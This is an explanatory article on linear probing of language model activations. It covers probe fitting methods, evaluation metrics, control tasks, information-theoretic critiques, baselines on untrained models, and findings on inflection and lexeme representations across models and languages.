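# Linear probes of language models: what they show about grammar, space and time

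## Activations, directions and linear probes

A linear probe is a small statistical model that researchers fit to the numbers inside a neural network, to test whether a weighted sum of them predicts some property of the input. With a language model, the input is text, and the property can be almost anything with a known right answer, such as whether a noun is plural, whether a sentence is grammatical, how far north a city lies, or what year a painter died. The probe can only multiply each number by a weight and add up the results, so if it can predict the latitude of cities that were not used to fit it, something inside the network varies with latitude in a very simple way.

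Probes recover number and tense, parts of sentence structure, grammaticality, the coordinates of places, and the dates of people and events. They could succeed for any of three reasons. The probe may have learned the property from the labels that researchers gave it. The property may follow from which words tend to occur near each other, in which case a much cruder model would do as well. Or the language model may represent the property and use it to predict text. Telling these explanations apart requires some technical background, starting with the numbers that a probe takes as input.

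### From text to vectors

Almost all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. The pieces are tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. A long place name may take three or four of them. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out what happens next. The model looks up each token in a large table, the embedding matrix, which holds one vector (a list of numbers) per token. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention block brings in information from other token positions, and a feed-forward block transforms the vector at each position separately. Both blocks add their output to the vector already there:

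new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

After the last layer, one more matrix turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities for the next token.

An activation is the vector that the model computes for one token at one layer, so a ten-token sentence in a 32-layer model such as Llama 3.1 8B yields 320 activations. The running vector at each token position is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself. After any layer, it is the sum of the original embedding and everything the layers so far have added. What one layer adds stays there until another layer removes it, so a probe at layer 20 may well pick up something that layer 3 added.

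Elhage and colleagues also conclude that rotating the whole residual stream, and adjusting the matrices that read from it and write to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. So there is no particular reason for the 17th number in an activation to mean anything by itself. It is more natural to look for a direction, a vector in activation space along which a property varies. A linear probe projects an activation onto a direction by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and summing the products. The result is a single number, called the reading.

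A researcher also has to choose which token's activation to probe. In a model that predicts left to right, each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions, so the activation over "New" in "New York City" cannot reflect the words that follow. Researchers usually choose the last token of whatever they are studying. *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) used the last token of each place's or person's name. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) used the last fragment of each word, and *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) used the last token of the sentence, generally a punctuation mark.

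### Three ways to fit a probe

The name "probe" comes from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which studied image recognition networks and compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. A probe must measure the network without changing it, so the researcher freezes the model, records its activations, and trains only the probe's weights.

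Alain and Bengio also saw that linear probes measure whether information is in a form that a weighted sum can pick out, rather than how much information is present. All the information a network receives about a photograph is in the pixels, yet a probe on the raw pixels fed to ResNet-50, an image classifier, got 99% of its answers wrong. A probe on the last block of layers got 31% wrong. The network's layers had put the information from the pixels into a form the probe could use, without adding to it.

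For a property that is a number, such as latitude, the standard method is ridge regression. Stack the activations of n items as the rows of a matrix A and write their true values as a list y. The probe's weights w are those that make the squared prediction errors, plus a penalty λ times the sum of the squared weights, as small as possible. A closed formula gives them:

w = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹ Aᵀy

Here Aᵀ is A with rows and columns swapped, and I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

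Suppose a model's activations had only two entries, and three cities had the activations (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1) and the latitudes 10, 40 and 50. Then AᵀA has rows (2,1) and (1,2), and Aᵀy is (60,90). With no penalty, the formula gives the weights (10,40), which reproduce all three latitudes exactly. For a held-out city at (0.5,1), the probe predicts 0.5 × 10 + 1 × 40 = 45. With λ = 1, the matrix to invert has rows (3,1) and (1,3), and the weights become (11.25, 26.25). The first weight rises slightly, but the length of the weight vector falls from about 41 to about 29. The prediction for the held-out city drops to about 31.9.

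On these numbers, the penalty only made the fit worse. But the unpenalized fit was perfect only because 50 happens to equal 10 plus 40; any other third latitude would have left an error. If every activation had a third entry, equal to 1 for the third city and 0 for the others, some set of weights would match any latitude for that city, and a perfect fit would no longer be evidence of anything. Activations in real language models have thousands of such spare entries. When the entries outnumber the items, AᵀA has no inverse, so the unpenalized formula gives no answer, and infinitely many sets of weights may fit the labels exactly, even if the labels are shuffled. Any λ above zero restores the inverse and penalizes large weights, so the fit favours patterns that many items share over quirks of a few.

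More data reduces the risk that a probe memorizes its training items, but doesn't remove it. Gurnee and Tegmark used 39,585 place names for their world map. The activations came from Llama 2, a family of models that Meta released in 2023, and had 4,096 to 8,192 entries each. They still warn that probes of this size can memorize substantially. They chose the penalty λ by leave-one-out cross-validation, which tests each candidate value by predicting every training item with a probe fitted to all the others.

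Ridge regression can also handle categories. Li and Subramani gave each grammatical class its own column of targets, 1 for members and 0 for everything else; the class with the highest output is the probe's answer. The more common tool for a yes-or-no property is logistic regression, which turns the weighted sum into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where h is the activation, w·h the weighted sum and b a constant. Wang and colleagues chose w and b to make the average of −log(probability given to the correct label) small, again with a penalty on the squared weights. No closed formula exists, but the problem is convex, which means that a computer following the slope downhill cannot get stuck in a false minimum.

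The remaining method needs no optimization. It takes the mean activation of the items that have the property and subtracts the mean activation of those that lack it. An item's score is the projection of its activation onto this difference between class means, w = μ₊ − μ₋.

These methods can disagree, and Marks and Tegmark (2023) explain why in *The Geometry of Truth*. In a toy example similar to theirs, plural moves an activation by (1,0) and singular moves it by (−1,0). An unrelated property, such as being at the start of a sentence, adds (1,1) when present and subtracts it when absent. The plurals then lie at (2,1) and (0,−1), and the singulars at (0,1) and (−2,−1). The difference between the means is (2,0), which is the direction along which the model stores number. But the plurals project onto (1,0) at 2 and 0, and the singulars at 0 and −2, so one plural ties with one singular. Logistic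 regression with little or no penalty finds a direction close to (1,−1) instead. Along (1,−1), both plurals are at 1 and both singulars at −1, because anything along (1,1) cancels out. This direction separates the classes better, but it is 45 degrees away from the one that stores number.

Marks and Tegmark studied true and false statements in Llama 2. They found the difference between means about as accurate as logistic regression, and altering activations along the directions it gave changed the model's output more. (For new data of the same kind, they also suggest multiplying the difference by the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix, which gives less weight to directions in which the items vary for unrelated reasons. This is linear discriminant analysis, an old method.) In medical question answering, *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty,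 and Corpus Shifts* (2026) also reports small gaps in accuracy between the two methods in every style of writing but one, where the difference between means did better in all four models. The choice of method seems to have little effect on accuracy, but more on what can be concluded about the direction.

### Scores and held-out items

Accuracy is the share of items that a probe labels correctly. It is misleading when most items have the same label. If 90 of 100 nouns are singular, a probe that always answers "singular" is 90% accurate.

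AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids this. It is the share of pairs, each with one item that has the property and one that doesn't, in which the item with the property gets the higher score. Ties count half. The toy case above has four pairs. The difference between means puts three in the right order and ties on the last, for an AUC of 0.875, while logistic regression gets 1. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average. AUC also needs no cut-off between "yes" and "no", so Wang and colleagues used it to compare a probe with a language model's sentence probabilities, which have no natural cut-off.

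For numerical targets, the main score is R², the share of the target's variance that the predictions explain. It is 1 minus the ratio of the sum of squared errors to the sum of the targets' squared distances from their mean. Perfect prediction gives 1, always predicting the mean gives 0, and worse predictions give negative values. Spearman rank correlation compares only the order of the predictions with the order of the targets. The penalized probe from the latitude example predicts 11.25, 26.25 and 37.5 for the three cities at latitudes 10, 40 and 50. Its R² on them is 0.60, but its rank correlation is 1 because the order is right. A high rank correlation with a modest R² therefore suggests that the probe's predictions are in the right order but on the wrong scale.

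These numbers mean little on the items used to fit the probe, for the reason shown by the spare third entry. Researchers therefore set some items aside, fit the probe on the rest, and score it on the items they set aside. A property is linearly decodable if a linear probe predicts it on those items. Every choice made along the way, such as which layer to probe, should also be made without using the items that provide the final score. Wang and colleagues chose their layers and penalties on a separate portion of their synthetic sentences, then scored the probes on benchmarks that people had written and labelled. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026), on signs of correct answers inside language models, instead reports the best AUC over all layers, chosen from the same scores it reports. The best of many noisy scores tends to be a little too high, even when each score is unbiased.

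Testing a probe on held-out items guards against memorizing particular cases. The probe could still have learned the property from its labels, so researchers also use other checks, such as control tasks with random labels.

### The linear representation hypothesis

A weighted sum should work if neural networks represent properties of their input as directions in activation space, an idea called the linear representation hypothesis.

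The idea that directions can represent relations comes from static word embeddings, which assign each word one fixed vector, learned from the words that occur around it. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, examined the word vectors inside a neural language model and found that each relation between words had its own roughly constant offset. For example, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result very close to the vector for "queen". The same method answered almost 40% of their questions about grammatical relations.

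The same year, in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, the paper behind word2vec, Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) built a larger test with 8,869 questions about meaning and 10,675 about grammar. To find the word that relates to "small" as "biggest" relates to "big", they computed biggest − big + small and looked for the nearest word vector. One of their two designs got 55% of the meaning questions and 59% of the grammar questions exactly right. They excluded the question's own words from the search, so an answer could be marked correct even if the vector for "small" or "biggest" was closer.

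The regularity was also less general than the famous examples suggest. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) report in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that GloVe, another set of static embeddings, scored 75% on one collection of analogies but below 30% on a larger, more varied one.

The hypothesis has since become very popular. Lee and colleagues counted 11 new papers using the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025. They distinguish a strong version, which says that all the features a network uses are linear directions, from a weak version, which says that some are. The strong version is false, since researchers have found days of the week arranged in a circle. No counterexample can refute the weak version, because it allows other features to be nonlinear. Lee and colleagues propose restricting the claim to one model, one layer, one property and one set of data.

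The choice of labels can greatly affect how well a linear probe works. Researchers probed a small transformer trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes trained to distinguish black discs from white were 62–75% accurate, but those trained to distinguish the discs of the player to move from the opponent's were 99% accurate. The board was linearly decodable, but researchers had not thought to label the discs this way at first.

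### Decodable, stored and used

"The model represents latitude linearly" can mean at least three things: that a linear probe can predict latitude from the activations, that the model stores latitude as a direction, or that the model uses latitude to produce its output. Papers often switch between these meanings, but showing that one holds does not by itself show that the next does.

A probe can decode information that the model does not store. Gurnee and Tegmark raise the possibility of a model that has one direction for each country and nothing finer. A probe could give each country's direction a weight equal to that country's latitude, and it would then put every city at the centre of its country. The probe might score well, but the model would represent only which country each city is in, and the probe would have learned the geography from its training labels.

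A model can also store a property that a linear probe fails to recover, so a failed probe is weak evidence that the property is missing. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) call features linearly represented if the activation is a sum of vectors, one per feature, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. The features are linearly accessible if linear probes can also recover every strength to within a small error. Models presumably have far more features than activation entries, so the vectors cannot all be at right angles, and each active feature slightly distorts the probe readings for the others. Garg and colleagues proved that if at most k of m features are active at once, an activation with on the order of k·log(m/k) entries can store them all so that a suitable nonlinear method recovers them. Linear probes need a number of entries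 that grows nearly with the square of k.

Even where a property is both stored and decodable, the storing direction and the probe's weights are different kinds of object, as the plural example showed. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) makes this point with a change of coordinates. Doubling the first entry of every activation also doubles the first entry of the offset from singular to plural, but the first weight of a probe must halve to give the same reading. Because both are lists of a few thousand numbers, it is easy to fit one and then mistakenly treat it as the other.

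Even a high probe score can't establish that a model uses the information the probe finds, because a probe only reads activations. Testing for use requires an intervention, in which researchers change an activation while the model runs and check whether the output changes. Marks and Tegmark asked Llama 2 to judge the false statement that Chicago is in Canada, then replaced single activations with ones saved from the same prompt with Toronto in place of Chicago. Where a swap pushed the answer from "false" towards "true", that activation mattered to the answer.

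Alain and Bengio showed that probes can decode information even from an untrained network, which has not learned to use it. They fitted probes to a network for reading handwritten digits before training it, when its weights were still random. The random layers alone reduced the probes' error from 8% to 2%.

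## How to tell what the probe learned from what the model holds

Testing a probe on held-out items shows whether it has only memorized its training items. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports 591 nonlinear probes that fitted their training data almost perfectly. On held-out items, 165 of them still did reasonably well and 426 failed almost completely. But held-out sentences consist mostly of words that also appeared in training. If a probe can identify the word "dog" from an activation, and "dog" was labeled a noun in training, it can output "noun" even if the model doesn't represent parts of speech.

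In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out that if activations preserve the input, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. High accuracy could then reflect what the probe learned from the labels more than what the model represents.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang's solution is to measure how well a probe does when it can succeed only by memorizing a label for each word. Their main example is part-of-speech tagging, with 45 possible tags. They assign each distinct word in the corpus a random tag, drawing common tags more often. "Dog" might be tagged as a preposition, and it keeps that tag wherever it occurs. They then train a new probe of the same design to predict these random tags from the same activations, and test it on held-out sentences. Grammar doesn't help with this task, so the probe has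 to identify each word and learn which tag goes with it. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real tags minus the accuracy on the random ones.

Suppose two probes must label 1,000 held-out nouns as singular or plural, and 900 of these nouns also occurred in training. In the control task, a coin flip fixes each word's label. A perfect memorizer gets the 900 familiar nouns right and about half of the other 100, so the ceiling is about 95%. Both probes get 950 nouns right with the real labels. With the random labels, probe A gets 600 right and probe B gets 930, so their selectivities are 35 and 2 points. B memorizes almost as well as anything could, so lookup alone might explain its 95%. A memorizes badly, so it must have relied on something that many nouns of the same number share. (B may have done so too, but its score is no evidence of it.)

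Hewitt and Liang ran the test on the first contextual layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, before transformers became dominant. They compared linear probes with multi-layer probes, which put one or more hidden layers of nonlinear units between the activation and the answer.

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
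| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Adding a second hidden layer of 1,000 units changed little, with scores of 97.3% on real tags and 93.2% on random ones. The probes score about the same on real tags, but the large nonlinear ones could have got almost all of their score by memorizing words. The linear probe memorizes much less, but still enough to get 71.2% of random tags right.

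In the last row of the table, cutting the probe's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered the score by 0.1 points on the real tags and 12.2 on the random ones. Dropout, which randomly switches off some inputs during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes at the time, but it did not reliably help. Limiting a probe's size makes it less likely that spare capacity explains its score, but it can also make the probe too weak. When the task was to find the word that each word depends on grammatically, the closest equivalent of a linear probe got 89.0% and a probe with one hidden layer got 92.3%. Hewitt and Liang suggest that some of this information is stored nonlinearly. But the probe with a hidden layer scored 93.0% on its control task, so memorization could also explain the gap.

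High selectivity makes it unlikely that a probe succeeds by looking up each word's label, but the probe can still use a cue that many words share. In their survey of interpretability research, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the example of word frequency, which correlates with part of speech. They also write that high selectivity indicates that the activations genuinely encode the property. That claim seems too strong given their own example.

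Assigning a random label to each word also makes sense as a check only when the suspected shortcut is memorizing a label for each word. Aduah and Meyer (2025), in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, used random labels for parts of speech in six languages, but not for the topics of news articles, where the label belongs to a whole text. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) rejects control tasks for probes that count letters in words, because the test words are new and the probe can't have memorized their answers.

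Sometimes a different control is enough. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict which activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning will work when transplanted into another run. Activations from early positions work more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One of the controls therefore shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes scored higher than this control, by an average of 0.284 AUC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

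### Simple probes or the best probes?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the whole idea of preferring a selective probe. They take the purpose of probing to be measuring how much information the activations R carry about the labels T, which is their mutual information:

I(T;R) = H(T) − H(T|R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about a label, in bits, before seeing the activation, and H(T|R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Nobody can compute H(T|R) directly, but a probe's expected loss, the average of −log₂(probability given to the correct label), is never smaller than H(T|R). Subtracting that loss from H(T) therefore gives a lower bound on the information the activation carries about the label, and the probe with the smallest loss gives the closest bound. If the goal is to estimate this information, choosing a probe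 with a higher loss because it is more selective makes the estimate worse.

Pimentel and colleagues also object to control tasks directly. A lookup table with no fitted weights solves a control task as well as anything can, so maximizing selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorizing. They question why a probe should be penalized for memorizing, since people learn a language partly by memorizing words.

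They prove that, under their definition, a model's activations contain exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence does, provided that different sentences always give different activations. The model computes its activations from the sentence, so it cannot add information about the grammar, and the condition ensures that it loses none. This is awkward, because a perfect probe would then reveal something about the language but nothing about the model. The same was true of Alain and Bengio's photographs, where all the information was already in the pixels.

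Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should work out how to define ease of extraction, and they accept that many advocates of simple probes had this in mind all along. The mutual information I(T;R) is the right measure of whether information is present at all. To find out whether a property is linearly decodable, researchers have to limit the probe to a weighted sum, because a more powerful probe would test something else.

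Real probes are also far from perfect. For each estimate, Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 multi-layer probes on BERT, an early transformer, and kept the best. In English, BERT's activations reduced the uncertainty about a word's part of speech from 3.61 bits to 0.23. In six of eleven languages, though, they appeared to carry slightly less information about part of speech than static word embeddings did. In theory this is impossible, because BERT's activations also identify the word. The estimates probably came out this way because the probes on BERT were further from the ideal.

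Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend the distinction between what the activations hold and what the probe has learned. They split the probe's loss into three parts:

loss = H(T) − I(T;R) + KL

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. It can't be negative, so a low enough loss requires informative activations, as Pimentel and colleagues say. But when one layer gives a lower loss than another, its activations may be more informative, or the probe may fit them better.

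Zhu and Rudzicz also show that, in theory, selectivity measured by loss has nearly the same error as Pimentel and colleagues' baseline, which scrambles or simplifies the activations instead of the labels. They say the two criteria "highly agree" in practice, but the rank correlations across more than 10,000 probe settings were only 0.09 to 0.16.

### Counting bits instead of errors

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how easily a probe can extract labels from a model's activations. In their setup, Alice has the activations and the labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. With K possible labels and no probe, each label takes log₂K bits. If Alice and Bob share a probe that gives the correct label probability p, the label takes −log₂p bits. But Bob doesn't start with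 the probe, so the total has to include the bits needed to convey it to him.

Their online code avoids sending the probe. Alice sends a small first block of labels without compression. She and Bob then fit identical probes to that block, and she uses hers to encode the next block. They refit the probes on everything sent so far and repeat until Bob has all the labels.

For example, the labels for 1,000 items, each with two possible values, might be sent in blocks of 100, 400 and 500. The first block takes 100 bits. If the labels follow a simple pattern, a probe fitted to those 100 items might give each correct label a probability of 0.9. The other 900 labels then take 0.152 bits each, or 137 bits, for a total of 237. If the labels are harder to learn, the probe might still give each correct label a probability of 0.5 after 100 items and reach 0.9 only after 500. The second block then takes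 400 bits and the last takes 76, for a total of 576. Both probes end up equally good, but the second needs 500 items instead of 100.

The alternative is a variational code, which sends the probe's weights explicitly and uses fewer bits for weights that need little precision. In Voita and Titov's version, fitting the probe also removes units it doesn't need. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites earlier work in which variational codes often overstated the description length and online codes came much closer. But in Voita and Titov's experiments, the two codes gave similar results.

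They repeated Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech test on ELMo with a probe that had two hidden layers. On the embedding layer, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), so its selectivity would be negative. But the random tags took more data to send, 267 kilobits against 163 for the real ones. On the first contextual layer, the random tags took 470 kilobits and the real ones 85. For that layer, the variational probe kept 55 and 35 of the 1,000 units in each of its hidden layers for the real tags, and 272 and 260 for the random ones.

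Description length also depended less on arbitrary choices such as the random seed. Probes were more accurate on ELMo's first contextual layer than on its second with one seed (97.48% to 97.31%) and less accurate with another (97.38% to 97.48%), but the two layers' description lengths differed clearly with both seeds. In a blog post on the method, Voita (2020) also objects to tuning probes for selectivity, because a setting that makes a probe fail on one control task may be a poor choice for other tasks.

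Description length and selectivity rank ELMo's first and second contextual layers in opposite orders. The first layer needs fewer bits for the real tags (85 kilobits to 103), but Hewitt and Liang's linear probe was more selective on the second (31.4 to 26.0). They suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer and that probes use it. Description length does not penalize this, so if recognizing words is an easy way to get the right tags, the code is short. A short code shows that the probe did not need much capacity or data, but it does not show which cue the probe used.

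### Untrained models

Another baseline is a copy of the model with its weights reset to random values. Researchers fit the same kind of probe to the copy's activations, using the real labels, and compare the scores. If the probe scores no higher on the trained model, training added nothing that the probe could detect.

Probes often do surprisingly well on untrained networks, as Alain and Bengio saw with handwritten digits. When Voita and Titov randomized every layer of ELMo above the word embeddings, probe accuracy fell only from 97.8% to 95.7% on parts of speech, and from 94.0% to 90.3% on grammatical relations between words. The embeddings still identified the words, and even random layers mix in information from neighbouring words. The gap was larger in the number of bits needed to encode the relation labels, which was 80 kilobits with the trained model and 103 with the random one.

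Comparing a trained model with a copy that keeps its embeddings but has random later layers isolates what those layers learned, while randomizing the embeddings too tests the effect of training as a whole. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a probe on a completely random BERT that told positive from negative film reviews with "nontrivial" accuracy. It recommends testing whether a trained model's score exceeds those of randomized copies, and reports that this eliminates some false discoveries and makes the remaining effects much smaller. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports a similar problem with another method, in which features extracted from trained and randomized models received similar scores.

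Untrained models and control tasks can give opposite verdicts. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, froze GPT-2, a small transformer from 2019, and fitted no classifier to its activations. Instead they learned a prefix of artificial input vectors that leads the model to produce the label as its next token. They compared this with two ordinary probes on part-of-speech tagging (all figures are percentages correct):

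| Method | Trained, real tags | Trained, random tags | Untrained, real tags | Untrained, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 13.14 | 7.66 |
| Multi-layer probe | 94.01 | 69.58 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Logistic regression | 89.56 | 48.75 | 38.84 | 35.76 |

Prompting is the worst of the three by selectivity, since it learned 74.48% of the random tags. It is the best when tested on the untrained model, where it barely beat always guessing the most common tag (12.58%) and so seems to have learned very little by itself.

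Li and colleagues trace the conflict to an assumption behind control tasks, that only the probe can learn random labels. If that were true, a probe would learn them about equally well from any activations, but all three methods did much worse with the untrained model. Accuracy on a control task therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe, and selectivity may be low partly because the trained model makes words very easy to recognize.

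The untrained model's result of 13.14% isn't decisive either, because it may show only that prompting needs a trained model. A prefix works by steering the model's own layers, and Li and colleagues suggest that the noise in a random network may prevent the prefix from learning.

If a probe does better on a trained model than on an untrained one, training made a difference, but the model may have learned only which words occur together. To check for this, researchers also train probes on static word embeddings for comparison. Only interventions can show whether the model uses what it learned.

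### Choosing a layer and splitting the data

A researcher who probes every layer and reports the best one has run many tests. With 21 layers, no real effect and a 5% false-positive rate, the chance of at least one false positive would be 66% if the layers were independent. They aren't, so the true figure is lower, but still well above 5%. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Without a correction for the number of tests, the standard analysis showed brain regions that seemed to respond.

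Choosing the layer on separate data removes the bias from picking the best test score, but the chosen layer may still be the wrong one for a different kind of data. Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, trained probes on questions to detect when a passage contradicts a model's stored knowledge. Yen then applied them to a model's restatements of biographies with altered dates, to separate claims that gave the true year from claims that copied the false one. Layer 20 was more accurate than layer 28 on held-out questions (88% versus 82%), but on the biographies its AUC was 0.63, compared with 0.98 for layer 28.

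Even an AUC of 0.98 was weaker evidence than it looks, because the middle 95% of random directions at layer 28 had AUCs between 0.09 and 0.91 on the 170 claims in this comparison. After a correction for testing 21 layers, only layer 28 beat the random directions, and only for two of the three ways Yen drew them. Barez and colleagues recommend reporting the trend across layers and how stable the results are across random seeds and data splits, as well as the peak result.

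A train/test split can also leak information when related items fall on both sides. Yen's training questions came in pairs, one version with a contradiction and one without. A random split often put one version in the training set and the other, with the opposite label, in the test set. Accuracy at layer 8 was 24.4%, far worse than guessing, and rose to 56% when both versions were in the same set. More often, near-copies have the same label, so leakage makes a probe look better than it is.

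The remedy is to split the data into training and test sets by group. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) describes sentences built from 340 contexts, with pairs that differ only in a word such as "man" or "woman". All sentences from one context go in the same set, so a probe can't succeed by recognizing a context from training. Splitting by group works only for the relations the researcher thought to group by. With place names, for example, a probe that recognizes only the country can still do well unless the researcher leaves whole countries out of the training set.

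## Number, tense and other word-level grammar

The words "walk", "walked", "jump" and "jumped" can be paired by meaning, which puts "walk" with "walked", or by grammar, which puts "walked" with "jumped" because both are in the past tense. Linguists call the word behind a set of forms a lexeme, so "walk", "walks" and "walked" belong to one lexeme. Inflection is a change in a word's form that marks grammar. A language model could group words by lexeme, by inflection or by both, since an activation has room for many directions.

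Li and Subramani tested how well probes recover a word's inflection and its lexeme. They used 25 models, from BERT Base with 110 million parameters to Llama 3.1 8B, and text in English, Chinese, German, French, Russian and Turkish in which linguists had annotated every word. At every layer, they fitted a linear probe and a multi-layer probe with 64 hidden units for each property. For the control task, they gave each distinct word form a random label.

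The English data contain 54,816 words in eight inflection classes: singular and plural nouns; base, past and third-person verbs; and adjectives like "big", "bigger" and "biggest".

### Inflection

The linear probes decoded English inflection with accuracy of about 0.9 to 1.0 at all depths. Accuracy was above 0.9 at most depths in Chinese, German, French and Russian, and about 0.8 to 0.9 in Turkish. The Turkish sample was about a ninth the size of the Russian one, which may explain part of the difference.

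Always answering "singular noun" would give an accuracy of 0.36 in English. A probe that recognized only parts of speech, and guessed the most common class for each, would get 0.73. Some of the score could come from telling nouns from verbs, but not all of it, because linear probes got 97% to 99% of plurals and 94% to 97% of past-tense verbs right in the 14 models for which Li and Subramani break down the results.

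These are the linear probes' English results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Depth in the model | Inflection accuracy | Inflection selectivity | Lexeme accuracy | Lexeme selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.912 | 0.041 | 0.864 | −0.003 |
| 25% | 0.971 | 0.516 | 0.794 | 0.132 |
| 50% | 0.974 | 0.482 | 0.796 | 0.146 |
| 75% | 0.976 | 0.474 | 0.816 | 0.140 |
| 100% | 0.962 | 0.497 | 0.749 | 0.117 |

At depth 0, an activation reflects little more than which token the word ends with. The probe got 91% of the real labels right at that depth, but also 87% of the random ones, so it could have been memorizing a label for each word. A quarter of the way through the model, it got 97% of the real labels right and only 46% of the random ones. Selectivity, the gap between these two accuracies, was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6 beyond the first layers in all six languages. At depth 0 it varied a lot between models,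 partly because wider activations make memorizing easier. It was 0.35 for BERT Base, which has 768 entries per activation, and 0.04 for Llama, which has 4,096.

The probe could still have relied on the word's ending, since most English past tenses end in "-ed". *Understanding or Memorizing?* (2026), a study of German articles, cites earlier multilingual probing in which grammatical features were easier to recover when word forms marked them clearly. German case was difficult to recover because the nouns mostly do not change form and the articles mark case and gender together.

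English third-person verbs partly test whether probes use more than a word's ending, because "walks" can be a verb or a plural noun. Averaged over layers, Li and Subramani's linear probes got 96% of third-person verbs right on BERT Base and 83% on GPT-2 Small. BERT's representation of a verb can draw on the whole sentence, but GPT-2's can draw only on the verb and the words before it, so the difference may come from context that follows the verb. If so, the probes on BERT use more than the ending. But Li and Subramani did not examine words whose form has more than one function, and third-person verbs are rare in their data.

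Rare classes caused many of the errors. Linear probes on BERT Base found 98% of plurals but only 76% of superlatives. Superlatives make up 0.5% of the English words, so these errors hardly affect overall accuracy. The multi-layer probe found 94% of superlatives. This could mean the model stores the superlative nonlinearly, but ridge regression also tends to do badly on classes with few examples.

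Overall, the extra layer helped very little. Halfway through BERT Base, the multi-layer probe scored 0.983 on inflection and the linear probe 0.977. On random labels, the multi-layer probe scored 0.567 and the linear one 0.421. As in Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech test, the hidden units mainly improved memorization, so linear probes were more selective in most models. (Qwen2.5 1.5B was an exception: its multi-layer probe was more selective in English.)

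Linear probes can easily decode a property even if it accounts for very little of the variance in a model's activations. In the middle layers of GPT-2, Pythia 6.9B and Qwen2.5 1.5B, a single direction accounts for at least 90% of the variance because a few activation entries are very large, up to about 8,000 in Qwen. Linear probes on these layers still decoded English inflection with accuracies of about 0.96 to 0.97.

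Li and Subramani then probed copies of OLMo 2 7B and Pythia 6.9B saved at different points in training. Inflection accuracy was high from the first copy. Pythia's first copy was saved after a single training step, when the model had learned almost nothing, so the probe must have been recognizing words. Selectivity, which is the better guide here, rose quickly over the first few copies and then stayed near its final value, which suggests that the models learned inflection early.

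### Lexemes

The accuracy of lexeme probes in English starts at 0.8 to 1.0 and falls with depth. It fell from 0.86 to 0.51 in BERT Base and from 0.91 to 0.31 in DeBERTa V3 Large, a later model of the same type. Accuracy fell less in newer models and partly recovered in some. In Gemma 2 2B, it fell from 0.94 to 0.69 halfway through the model, rose to 0.79, then fell to 0.73. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same pattern for probes that identify the token itself, so it is likely that lexeme probes mostly recognize tokens.

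Outside English, accuracy often started low. With Qwen2.5 7B in Russian, it rose from 0.32 at depth 0 to 0.96 a quarter of the way through the model. The model probably splits many Russian words into fragments, and the last fragment does not identify the word until attention has added information from the others.

Li and Subramani describe lexeme selectivity as close to zero, and their tables show values from about −0.04 to 0.22 for linear probes. They conclude that the high early accuracy comes mostly from surface correlations. A lexeme probe can succeed by memorizing that "walked" goes with "walk", just as a control probe can memorize a random label for "walked", so high accuracy is weak evidence that the model groups the forms of a word together.

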